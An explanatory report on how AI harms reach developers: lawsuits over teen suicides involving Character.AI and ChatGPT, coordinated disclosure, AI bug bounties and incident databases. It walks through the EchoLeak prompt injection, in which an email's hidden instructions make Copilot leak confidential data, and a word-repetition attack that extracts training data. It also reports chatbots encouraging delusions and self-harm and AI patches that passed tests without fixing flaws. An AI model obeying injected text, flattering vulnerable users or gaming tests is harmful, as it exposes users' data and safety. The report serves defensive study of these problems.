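Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, Florida, died by suicide on 28 February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to fictional characters. Its maker, Character Technologies, trained its own model, so it was both developer and deployer. Setzer had been getting into trouble at school and had seen a therapist, but neither the school nor the therapist is known to have contacted the company.

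His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google on 22 October 2024, almost eight months after his death. On the same day Character.AI announced changes that included adjusting its models to show minors less sensitive or suggestive content, and notifying users who had spent an hour on the app. Before the filing, it had added a pop-up that directed people to a suicide hotline if they typed certain phrases about self-harm.

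Larger changes took longer. In December 2024, after families in Texas had also sued, the company announced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025 it said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. This change most directly addressed what had happened to Sewell, and it came 21 months after his death. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators, so the lawsuit was probably only one of several pressures. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case.

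The first known harm therefore came no later than the death in February 2024. It is not known when any institution connected the death to the app. The October lawsuit is the first well-documented notice to the developer, although lawyers or reporters may have contacted it earlier. The first clearly dated changes announced after the death came the same day as the lawsuit.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

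Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT. They sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him information about suicide methods, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

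Both descriptions of the conversations could be accurate. On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. It acknowledges that safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

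Some of the improvements OpenAI described came before the lawsuit. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o earlier in August, and OpenAI says the new model reduced poor responses in mental health emergencies by more than 25%. ChatGPT already suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI said it had planned to publish more about its work on distress after its next major update, but brought the announcement forward because of the recent cases.

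OpenAI also said it would "soon" introduce parental controls, and that it was working on an update to help GPT-5 respond to someone losing touch with reality. It was exploring ways for users to reach a trusted contact quickly. The parental controls arrived on 29 September, about five weeks after the lawsuit. Some of the work had probably begun earlier, since five weeks is a short time to design and build such controls, but the lawsuit and the coverage may well have moved up the date.

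The first known harm to Adam occurred by 11 April 2025, and no school or clinic is known to have recognised ChatGPT's role. OpenAI held his conversations throughout, but the first public notice it received of his death was the lawsuit filed on 26 August. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in late April, the first relevant change after his death, but it had released that update only after he died. It introduced break reminders and GPT-5 before the lawsuit, and parental controls after it.

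### What a lawsuit can uncover

OpenAI's form promises a reporter confirmation of receipt, but in a lawsuit a court can order the developer to hand over chat logs, safety tests, internal warnings and records of who approved a release. These documents can show whether staff knew of a fault and why they didn't fix it. The chat logs can also show how the model replied, which matters in cases such as the Brazilian farmer's, where the defence says police received only the user's side of the conversation. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, British Columbia obtained an order for the attacker's chats after OpenAI refused to provide them.

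Court disclosure doesn't always inform the public. OpenAI submitted Adam Raine's transcripts under seal, which protects his privacy but prevents outside researchers from studying how the safeguards failed. Because Garcia settled, no trial would examine Character.AI's internal evidence in public. Much of the detail in the Raines' original complaint came from their son's phone, so a family without access to the phone or account would have had far less to include.

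A lawsuit may also make a developer more cautious about what it admits. Its lawyers may advise engineers who know what went wrong not to describe it. A confidential report from a hospital would be less likely to have this effect, but the developer could also ignore it more easily.

State governments can sue over a wider range of harms than a bereaved family can. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and the harms they cite include suicide, violence, delusions, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so courts in nine states may consider many of the same claims at once. Five private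 suits were filed in the same week as the eight state suits, four on behalf of people who say OpenAI's products harmed them. It is too soon to say whether any of these cases will lead to changes in a model.

### Which harms get attention

Press coverage and lawsuits disproportionately involve deaths and victims whom the public can identify. Suicide dominated the news articles that Chung and colleagues analysed, whereas delusions were the most common problem in the Danish psychiatric records. Although one study counted articles and the other counted patients, the contrast suggests that a developer relying on the news would get a distorted picture of what clinicians see.

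A successful lawsuit also needs evidence and a known defendant. The Raines had both, because the conversations on their son's phone showed which product he had used. The families at Lancaster Country Day School had evidence of the images but couldn't name the companies. A patient who recovers from a delusion may not want a reporter or a court to read the conversation. Someone who gets slightly wrong medical advice usually has too little at stake to hire a lawyer.

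Publicity can still get a company to act within days when a fault is easy to see, as it did with FoloToy's talking bear and the sycophantic GPT-4o update. But a company under public pressure has an incentive to focus on the case in the headlines. After two teenagers died, Character.AI restricted its app for minors and OpenAI introduced parental controls. Those measures would not have protected Ms A, who was 26, or the 60-year-old man who replaced his table salt with bromide.

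## Vulnerability disclosure rules and how far they fit AI harms

People who found flaws in software once had to choose between keeping quiet and going public, much like a doctor whose complaint gets no answer. Over about 30 years, researchers and software companies settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes.

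### From a private report to a public notice

Suppose a researcher discovers that strangers can open the private albums in a photo app. Coordinated disclosure usually takes these steps:

1. The researcher sends the maker a private report, with the affected version and a demonstration of the problem.
2. The maker acknowledges the report and gives the researcher a contact.
3. The maker's engineers follow the researcher's instructions to reproduce the problem.
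4. They score its severity, so that they can fix the worst flaws first.
5. They write a fix, and the researcher often checks that it works.
6. The maker, the researcher or both publish a notice, and customers install the fix.

If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many companies, the researcher can turn to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). It has coordinated disclosures since 1988, according to *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats installing the fix as a separate phase, because a patch protects only the machines that are running it.

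The notice usually carries a CVE identifier, a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. MITRE manages the catalogue, and many software companies can assign numbers for their own products. A maker, a customer and a journalist can use the number to be sure they mean the same flaw. AI harms have no such number, so it is hard to tell when two accounts describe the same patient, as with Ms A at UCSF.

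The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security flaw from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. Some of its questions cover how hard the attack is, such as whether the attacker needs a password or the victim must click on something. Others cover the damage to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can alter it) and availability (whether they can stop the system from working). A formula turns the answers into a score. A company can't decide what to fix first from the score alone. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends also considering whether attackers are using the flaw, how exposed the affected systems are and what the business would lose.

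### Why researchers trust the arrangement

The customary deadline for fixing a reported flaw is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used products, reported one in Apple's image software on 30 October 2026, and its *Reporting Transparency* lists the deadline as 28 January 2027. The team began publishing such dates in 2025, about a week after each report (Willis, 2025). CERT/CC allows only 45 days, then publishes the flaw whether or not a patch exists. It may wait longer if the repair is especially hard, or publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw.

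The deadline pushes the maker to act and encourages the researcher to wait before publishing. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* warns that without a responsible route to publication, researchers often feel they have to go public to make a company act. CERT/CC also credits the finder and publishes the maker's reply, even when the maker disputes the finding. Following this process helps researchers show that they acted in good faith, which can keep them out of legal trouble. The campaigners who reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers to OpenAI received a single reply and had no deadline to invoke or coordinator to contact.

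### A flaw that let an assistant leak data

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and documents. They named the flaw EchoLeak. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for the assistant. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot might retrieve that email as background and follow the instructions in it. It would then put confidential information into a web address that the employee's browser loaded automatically, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

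This case fits every step of the routine. The researchers had a demonstration, and Microsoft's engineers could send the same email to a test account and check whether data leaked. A model may not obey such an email every time, but a single success proves the leak exists. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 because the attack worked over the internet, needed no password or click, and exposed confidential data. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published a notice in June 2025 under the identifier CVE-2025-32711.

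Even so, the repair took about five months, well over the customary 90 days. Aim's Adir Gruss told Fortune that involving the right teams at Microsoft took time because the flaw was so new. Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found related problems in May, and Aim held back its findings until Microsoft had finished.

Microsoft said the Copilot flaw had affected no customers, so there is no date of first harm. Microsoft received the first notice in January 2025 and first tried to fix the flaw in April. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, which makes Microsoft the deployer, but Microsoft could fix the flaw without waiting for OpenAI to change a model.

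### A chatbot that encourages a delusion

Ms A's doctors had the chat logs in which ChatGPT encouraged her belief that she could reach her dead brother. If they had sent those logs to OpenAI as a disclosure, the first two steps would have been possible with her consent, but problems would have begun when OpenAI tried to reproduce the chatbot's responses.

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so an engineer learns little from one harmless answer. Suppose ChatGPT encourages a delusion in 1 of every 200 conversations like Ms A's (an invented rate). An engineer who repeats the conversation 20 times has about a 90% chance of missing the problem, and needs about 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. To tell reliably whether an update had halved the rate, the company would need roughly 9,000 conversations with each version. Each would have to run as long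 as Ms A's, with someone simulating a grieving, sleepless user.

The original model may also no longer be available. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that users often can't see which version they are using, and that nobody outside the company can reproduce a problem once the company has changed the model. OpenAI, for example, changed its model before Ms A's second admission.

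The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) would not help measure the severity of this case. Its formula gives a score of zero when there is no damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The chatbot disclosed no secret data, altered no files and kept running normally, so the score would be zero however ill the patient became.

No single patch would end the behaviour either. A rule against discussing dead relatives would fail many grieving people and do nothing for someone who believes they have made a great discovery. Retraining can make encouragement rarer, but OpenAI would have no obvious point at which to call the flaw fixed. A deadline could still work for something the company can finish, such as publishing the measured rate of harmful answers before and after an update.

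The reason for keeping the report private is also weaker. Publishing EchoLeak early would have helped attackers steal data. An attacker gains very little from learning that a chatbot encourages delusions, but a relative who learns it might check someone's phone. The warning could go out immediately, as long as the patient's transcript is protected.

Some flaws fall between these two cases. In 2023 researchers, several of them at Google, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it reproduce passages from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. OpenAI could block that request quickly, but the memorised text would remain in the model, and another prompt might still extract it.

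### Disclosure based on what a model is for

Cattell and colleagues propose an adapted routine called coordinated flaw disclosure. They start from the fact that people expect a model to make mistakes. The maker of a spam filter learns almost nothing from one message that gets through, but a reliable way of getting any message through is worth reporting. Other errors are unacceptable even once, and there is no general rule for identifying them.

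The proposed solution is to judge each model against its developer's own description of it. The developer would publish a document stating what the model is for, how well it should perform and which problems the developer doesn't intend to fix. A reporter would submit inputs and outputs that contradict this description. The developer could reject the report if the samples don't show the problem or are statistically misleading, or if the behaviour is out of scope. The reporter could then appeal to an independent panel, which could examine the developer's confidential data. After accepting a report, the developer would keep the samples and automatically test later versions on them to check whether the flaw had returned.

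With access to OpenAI's data, the outside panel could have made a difference in Ms A's case by checking how common conversations like hers are. OpenAI could fairly answer that one bad conversation among hundreds of millions proves little, but without the panel, only OpenAI can measure how often they happen.

The weakness of this approach is that developers can limit what they must answer for by promising little. Cattell and colleagues contrast the extensive description that Meta published for its Llama 2 model with Mistral's sparse one. They suggest adding a use to a model's scope once enough people use the model that way, even if the developer didn't intend it. Under such a rule, a company whose terms disclaim medical use might still have to accept reports about mental health conversations, because so many people have them. Someone would need to set the threshold, and developers would probably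 resist a low one.

A version of the idea was tried in August 2024 at the hacker conference DEF CON, where 495 people tested OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. They could earn money by showing that the model's documentation needed to change. Better documentation helps companies choose a model, but it wouldn't reach many people in Ms A's position.

### Common reports, legal protection and a central office

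*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and a large group of researchers, lawyers and security specialists, covers a wider range of flaws and focuses on the people who report them. It proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it affects. Some of the same researchers later built FLARE-AI, which puts the standard form into practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) also recommends a disclosure centre with standard templates.

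The reason for a centre is that several models can share a flaw, and whoever finds it may tell only one of the companies. CERT/CC faced an extreme case when it warned that attackers could fool any image classifier or similar model trained by a very common method. It couldn't work out whom to notify, because no company owns the method and outsiders often can't tell which products rely on it. A centre would have the same difficulty with a nudify app whose underlying model nobody can identify.

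Researchers also want a "safe harbour", a company's promise not to sue or ban people who test its products in good faith. Without it, someone who checks whether a model will produce dangerous instructions may lose their account for breaking the terms of service, and could be sued under anti-hacking laws. The risk is greatest for independent researchers, who have no employer to pay for a lawyer.

A promise of this kind would help a school or clinic less. A psychiatrist who forwards a chat log faces legal risk for disclosing a patient's information, not for hacking, and a developer can't waive the patient's rights. She would need a consent form and a secure place to send the log.

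### What companies and governments had adopted by late 2026

Bug bounties now cover more kinds of problems, but mostly ones that resemble security flaws. OpenAI's safety bounty rewards repeatable attacks on AI agents. Anthropic's has focused on jailbreaks that get past its safeguards on many topics at once. Google's bounty for AI products covers three of the four kinds of prompt attack it defines, according to Longpre and colleagues. Mozilla's 0DIN programme takes reports about any company's generative AI. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only if the company they are testing has adopted it.

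Even a flaw that looks like a security problem can fall outside a company's rules. In February 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had declined to fix a flaw in extensions for its Claude desktop app that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking anything.

Many smaller AI companies have no reporting channel. In 2025 researchers at the University of Edinburgh found that more than a third of 264 AI vendors had no established way to report a vulnerability. Fewer than a fifth explicitly mentioned AI-related risks, and policies often excluded jailbreaks and false answers. The study counted what companies had published, so it doesn't show how quickly they respond. No comparable figures exist for response times to reports of harm. In ordinary software, flaws that attackers were already using typically took three months to patch, according to Moody's findings reported by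 Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026.

Governments have mainly strengthened the security route. On 15 July 2026 cybersecurity bodies in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a guide from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. They advise companies to publish a clear disclosure policy, promise a safe harbour and avoid blanket secrecy agreements, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release “Best Practices” Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*. According to TechInformed, they also warn that staff may overlook, undervalue or accidentally disclose a report that arrives through customer support. A teacher or doctor would probably send a report that way.

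MITRE launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024, in which participating organisations exchange anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems and other failures. Its report form has 15 required fields and suits a company's security team better than a school office. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a national AI information-sharing centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The centre's stated purpose is to share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies, so reports about delusions or fake nudes would fall outside it. It is unclear how far the proposal has progressed.

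The US government has also set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks software flaws found by AI and removes duplicates. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown but thought the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. Gold Eagle has no role when an AI product hurts someone.

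### The 2026 backlog of AI-found flaws

Security teams needed that help because AI had made flaws much easier to find. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source software and reports what it finds to the maintainers, who look after each project, often as volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November.

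| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to have been patched | 629 |

The numbers don't form a simple sequence, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the outside review. But the biggest drop is at that review. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as limited by the number of people available to check findings.

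Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck gives a more critical count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. The ledger also contained more than 1,600 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries.

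Anthropic counts 629 patches, nearly three times VulnCheck's 217. The ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, so it may well show fixes late. Garrity himself has found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 understates the project's results. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that the criticism only partly holds up. But even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest were too recent to judge fairly, since more than 4,600 ledger entries had appeared since early September.

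The quality of the reports is also in dispute. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says this figure includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer may never fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, published 34 reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities, and each of those took time to reject. Six were minor, and nine still awaited a decision. These reports may not have gone through the outside review, and one project is a small sample.

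Companies with paid security staff seem to cope better. In an update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious flaws. The models seldom blocked every route of attack without changing how the software behaved, and some patches passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Newer models may do better.

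The CVE catalogue is also under strain. In November it passed 100,000 new entries for the year. CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of the catalogue's data, but experts said the plan left the problem of identifying affected software unsolved (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). The catalogue also had a contracting crisis in 2025, and an amendment proposed since then would write CISA's role into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*).

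### If reports of harm multiplied

Reports about people would be slower to check than reports about code. A computer can often test whether a program crashes on a given input. Someone reviewing a report like Ms A's has to read a long conversation, consider the patient's history and decide whether the model's replies were unreasonable. If doctors or relatives each week reported one in a thousand of the 560,000 weekly users in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, and each report took four hours to assess, OpenAI would need 56 full-time reviewers for this type of harm alone. The reporting rate and review time are guesses, but a better reporting form would not be enough without people to assess the reports.

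A form that sends each report to several organisations, as FLARE-AI does, saves the sender time but could lengthen the queues, because every recipient has to open the same case. Anthropic's newer scanning service creates a similar problem. Maintainers can request scans and check the results themselves, which moves work from Anthropic's reviewers to people who may have less time. A coordination centre would help more if it removed duplicates and checked reports before forwarding them, but it would need its own clinicians and child-protection specialists.

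Triage would also need a severity scale that CVSS can't supply. It could be based on whether anyone was in hospital or in immediate danger, whether the harm was continuing and how many people were using the same version. Duplicate reports would matter more than they do for coding errors, where a second report adds little once the maintainer knows about the problem. A second patient with the same kind of transcript is a reason to move the case up the queue. Software could group similar reports and leave human reviewers to read the urgent and unfamiliar ones.

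Deadlines would be the easiest part of software vulnerability disclosure to copy, and also the easiest to get wrong. A developer required to answer every harm report within 90 days could meet the deadline by sending form letters, without hiring anyone to read the reports. A hospital that received such a letter might assume that someone had checked the model and stop pursuing the case.

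## What public databases of AI incidents record and who uses them

A doctor or parent who can't get a developer to act can submit the case to a public database instead. Several organisations run searchable databases of AI incidents, hoping companies will read about past mistakes and avoid them. For that to happen, the case has to be in a database, and someone who can change the model has to read the entry.

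### Five databases and how they work

Human editors compile the AI Incident Database from public documents, mostly news articles but also court filings and regulators' notices. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part, meaning that the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without AI. A voice-cloning scam that a bank employee stops in time counts as a near harm. A chatbot's wrong answer that nobody relied on usually doesn't count. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true.

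The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, leaves almost all of this work to software. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a small OpenAI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The software then labels each article separately and gives the event the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary. The models listed in the methodology are GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini, and newer ones might make fewer mistakes.

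AIAAIC, short for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies, works much like the AI Incident Database. Members of the public submit cases from the news and trade press, and editors review them. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises both databases for lacking a standard structure.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records flaws in AI systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports drawn from published software vulnerabilities, automated tests of language models and failures found by outside researchers. AVID distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure. For now it adds only reports, because researchers haven't agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

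The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's cases by risk, cause and severity. It collects no cases of its own, so it omits any that the database's editors missed.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC | AVID | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of entries** | News and other public documents, submitted by editors and the public | News, gathered automatically | News and trade press, submitted by the public | Published flaws, automated tests, researchers' reports | AI Incident Database |
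| **Who classifies them** | Human editors | Language models | Human editors | Submitters and maintainers, helped by software | Language model |
| **What counts** | Alleged harm or near harm involving AI | Actual harm (incident) or plausible harm (hazard) | Incidents and controversies | A documented failure of a general-purpose AI system | Same as the AI Incident Database |
| **Size** | Entry numbers up to 1697 (September 2026) | About 18,700 entries (end of October 2026) | Hundreds of incidents (2025) | 277 reports added in the 2026 rebuild, plus older ones | 1,600 incidents |
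| **Update speed** | No fixed schedule | Daily | Unknown | New release planned every one to two weeks | No fixed schedule |
| **Is the developer notified?** | No such step described | No such step described | Unknown | No such step described | No such step described |

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists about 11 times as many events as the AI Incident Database, but its total includes hazards that harmed nobody, such as Poland's purchase of military drones and Google's launch of a model with strong hacking skills.

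Developers usually have to find entries about their systems on their own. AVID is a partial exception because many of its entries copy flaws that already have a CVE number, which the developer has probably heard about through coordinated disclosure. No similar process tells developers about a chatbot encouraging a delusion before the entry appears.

### One story in two databases

In late December 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that psychiatrists were increasingly linking psychosis to chatbot use, and news sites in many countries rewrote the story. The OECD's software gathered more than 30 articles, most of them in Chinese or Serbian, into one entry, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, and labelled it an incident.

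Most of the articles describe people who became ill or died, so the label is reasonable. But the software classed a question-and-answer piece on chatbots and mental health as a hazard, and a few other articles as "complementary information", meaning background. One of these was about a job opening at OpenAI, and another, a guide to using ChatGPT with other companies' apps, had nothing to do with psychosis. The entry also includes an article about a man who became anxious after depending on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The entry's summary names only ChatGPT, so a DeepSeek employee who read only the summaries would miss a case about their own product.

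An editor following the AI Incident Database's guide could split the same story into several incidents, one for each death or murder with its own date and victim, even if they all came from one article. The editor would add later articles and lawsuits about a death to its existing entry. The psychiatrists' general observation about dozens of patients would become an "issue", the database's term for a hazard or a concern not tied to a specific event. Separate entries are more useful to a developer because each can help it find one person's conversation.

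Automated grouping can also split one event in two. On 30 October 2026 the OECD monitor had two entries related to the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to one, hackers used AI to find weaknesses and launder the money. According to the other, human hackers carried out the theft without AI, and the hazard was Elon Musk's warning about future thefts by AI agents. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and OECD acknowledges that later articles will probably become separate events. The Lancaster school case, whose facts emerged over three years, could therefore appear several times.

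### Where human editors struggle

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues reviewed more than 750 incidents and found that people have trouble drawing these boundaries too. Some harms have no clear date. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, or when the harm ended, since some children went into foster care. Editors could treat the scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for each family.

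A popular chatbot can make the same mistake with thousands of people, so the database allows an entry to have "variants", which are separate events with the same system, a similar cause and a similar harm. An incident may also harm society without having an identifiable victim, as when YouTube reportedly recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result.

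Some facts are also permanently lost, for example when a company's logs were incomplete or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues expect such gaps to remain even where the law requires companies to report incidents.

Judging severity is just as uncertain. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers with AI research backgrounds read the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched or beat the human score on severity. However, four of the eight models agreed with the reviewers' final labels for risk levels under the EU's AI Act less often than chance would predict.

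The researchers then rewrote the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five kinds of classification. But they developed the new instructions on the same 10 incidents, so the result may not hold for the other 1,590. Readers should not rely on a chart showing that AI incidents are becoming more severe unless the change is large.

### Why a system failed and who answered for it

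The main criticism of news-based databases is that they rarely show why a system failed. A reporter can describe a crash or a fake nude but usually can't see the model, the logs or the company's tests. Cases that a regulator has investigated are better documented. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, official reports were detailed enough for one researcher to identify 24 sources of risk, from the technology to the company's organisation and culture.

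Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept this criticism in *From Incidents to Insights*, but argue that the articles are still valuable because they show whom people hold responsible and who responds. To test this, they analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports, covering 48 incidents, as "responses", a tag meant for official statements from a developer or deployer.

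Only five of the 163 fitted that description. The rest were reactions from other people, such as victims and lawmakers, or comments that a journalist or regulator had obtained from a company. One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. In the official statements, the companies said they intended to improve, but none gave enough technical detail for another company to learn from.

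Richards and colleagues also found that incidents were no more likely to get a response when a company could be identified. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. Most of the tagged responses came from people outside the companies, who may well speak up more when there is no company to hold responsible, so these figures don't show that unidentified developers respond more often than known ones.

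One such entry covers a case in Westfield, New Jersey, where AI-made nude images of girls at the local high school circulated in the summer of 2023. The school learned of them in October. The entry's 21 tagged responses describe parents organising, police who had no images to work from, and a 14-year-old student and her mother lobbying for new laws. State and federal politicians took up their cause. The database identifies no developer, and no developer is known to have been notified or to have made changes. Legislators could learn a lot from the entry about what victims lacked, but it does not identify the app that engineers would need to test.

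### Which cases are missing

Journalists favour surprising and controversial cases, and only some of their articles reach the AI Incident Database. Richards and colleagues found that almost all of its reports were in English and that a handful of people, mostly editors, had each submitted hundreds. Large technology companies had developed or deployed the system in 35% of incidents. The editors warn that wealthy countries, well-known companies and spectacular events are probably overrepresented. The OECD monitor covers more languages, as its psychosis entry shows, but it also depends on news coverage.

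*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) quotes Atherton, an editor of the AI Incident Database, as saying that all the world's reporting is "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". In 2025 alone, the FBI labelled about 13 times as many complaints as AI-related as the database has entries for all years, which gives a rough idea of how small that fraction might be. The FBI's label is loose, but even if nine in ten of those complaints were mislabelled, the rest would still outnumber the database's entries.

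Cases inside schools, hospitals and police files usually appear in public databases only after someone makes them public. In September 2026, four of the five newest incidents on *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* involved someone who had been arrested or charged. The fifth came from an Australian patient who told a broadcaster that an AI scribe had falsely recorded her as using psychedelic mushrooms. Privacy rules keep the 38 patients in the Danish psychiatric records from appearing as individual incidents.

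An entry may also lack the information a developer needs to recognise its own product. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton explains that when a scam spreads on Facebook or Instagram, articles name Meta but not the tool that made the scam.

These gaps make trends hard to interpret. Reported incidents in the database rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, which Atherton attributes partly to closer media attention. On the OECD monitor, incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's cases into 14 themes and finds that some receive comparatively less coverage over time. Coverage of a theme could fall because the harm became rarer or because editors no longer considered it new.

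### The delay between event and entry

The OECD monitor is much faster than the AI Incident Database. Its software runs daily and processes events from the previous one to four days. But that delay is counted from the news coverage, and the harm may have happened months or years earlier.

The AI Incident Database doesn't publish the typical delay between a news report and its entry, and the delay varies widely among recent entries. The Australian broadcaster ABC published the patient's story on 14 August 2026, and it entered the database five weeks later, on 18 September. Another September entry concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife. A local television station had reported his arrest nearly four years earlier, on 31 October 2022.

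Some of the delay is outside the editors' control. On 1 October 2024 a student stabbed three five-year-old boys in Zürich. The database entry dates from September 2026 and relies on an article about the indictment, in which prosecutors described how he had used ChatGPT to plan the attack. The press covered the stabbing immediately, but the editors may have had no reason to record it until prosecutors connected it to AI.

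Anyone can download the database and calculate the delay between each incident and its submission. The result would probably be too low, because editors use the date of a lawsuit or article when they can't establish when the harm occurred. AVID has delays too, and many entries with 2026 numbers in its *Database* concern flaws reported in March 2025, at least nine months earlier.

### Do developers use the databases?

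McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, counts more than 400,000 active users of the AI Incident Database in 2025 and lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations, corporations, consultants and teachers among those who rely on it. In November 2025 the site transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times, though McGregor suspects that AI agents generated some of the traffic. The MIT tracker's results have appeared in the 2026 World Disasters Report and in TIME.

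The database has become more expensive to run because more people use it. McGregor is seeking sponsors among companies that sell risk and compliance services, and offers them direct input into its development. These companies benefit when AI incidents seem numerous, so the editors will need to keep control of what counts as an incident. Losing the database would leave a large gap, because CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public.

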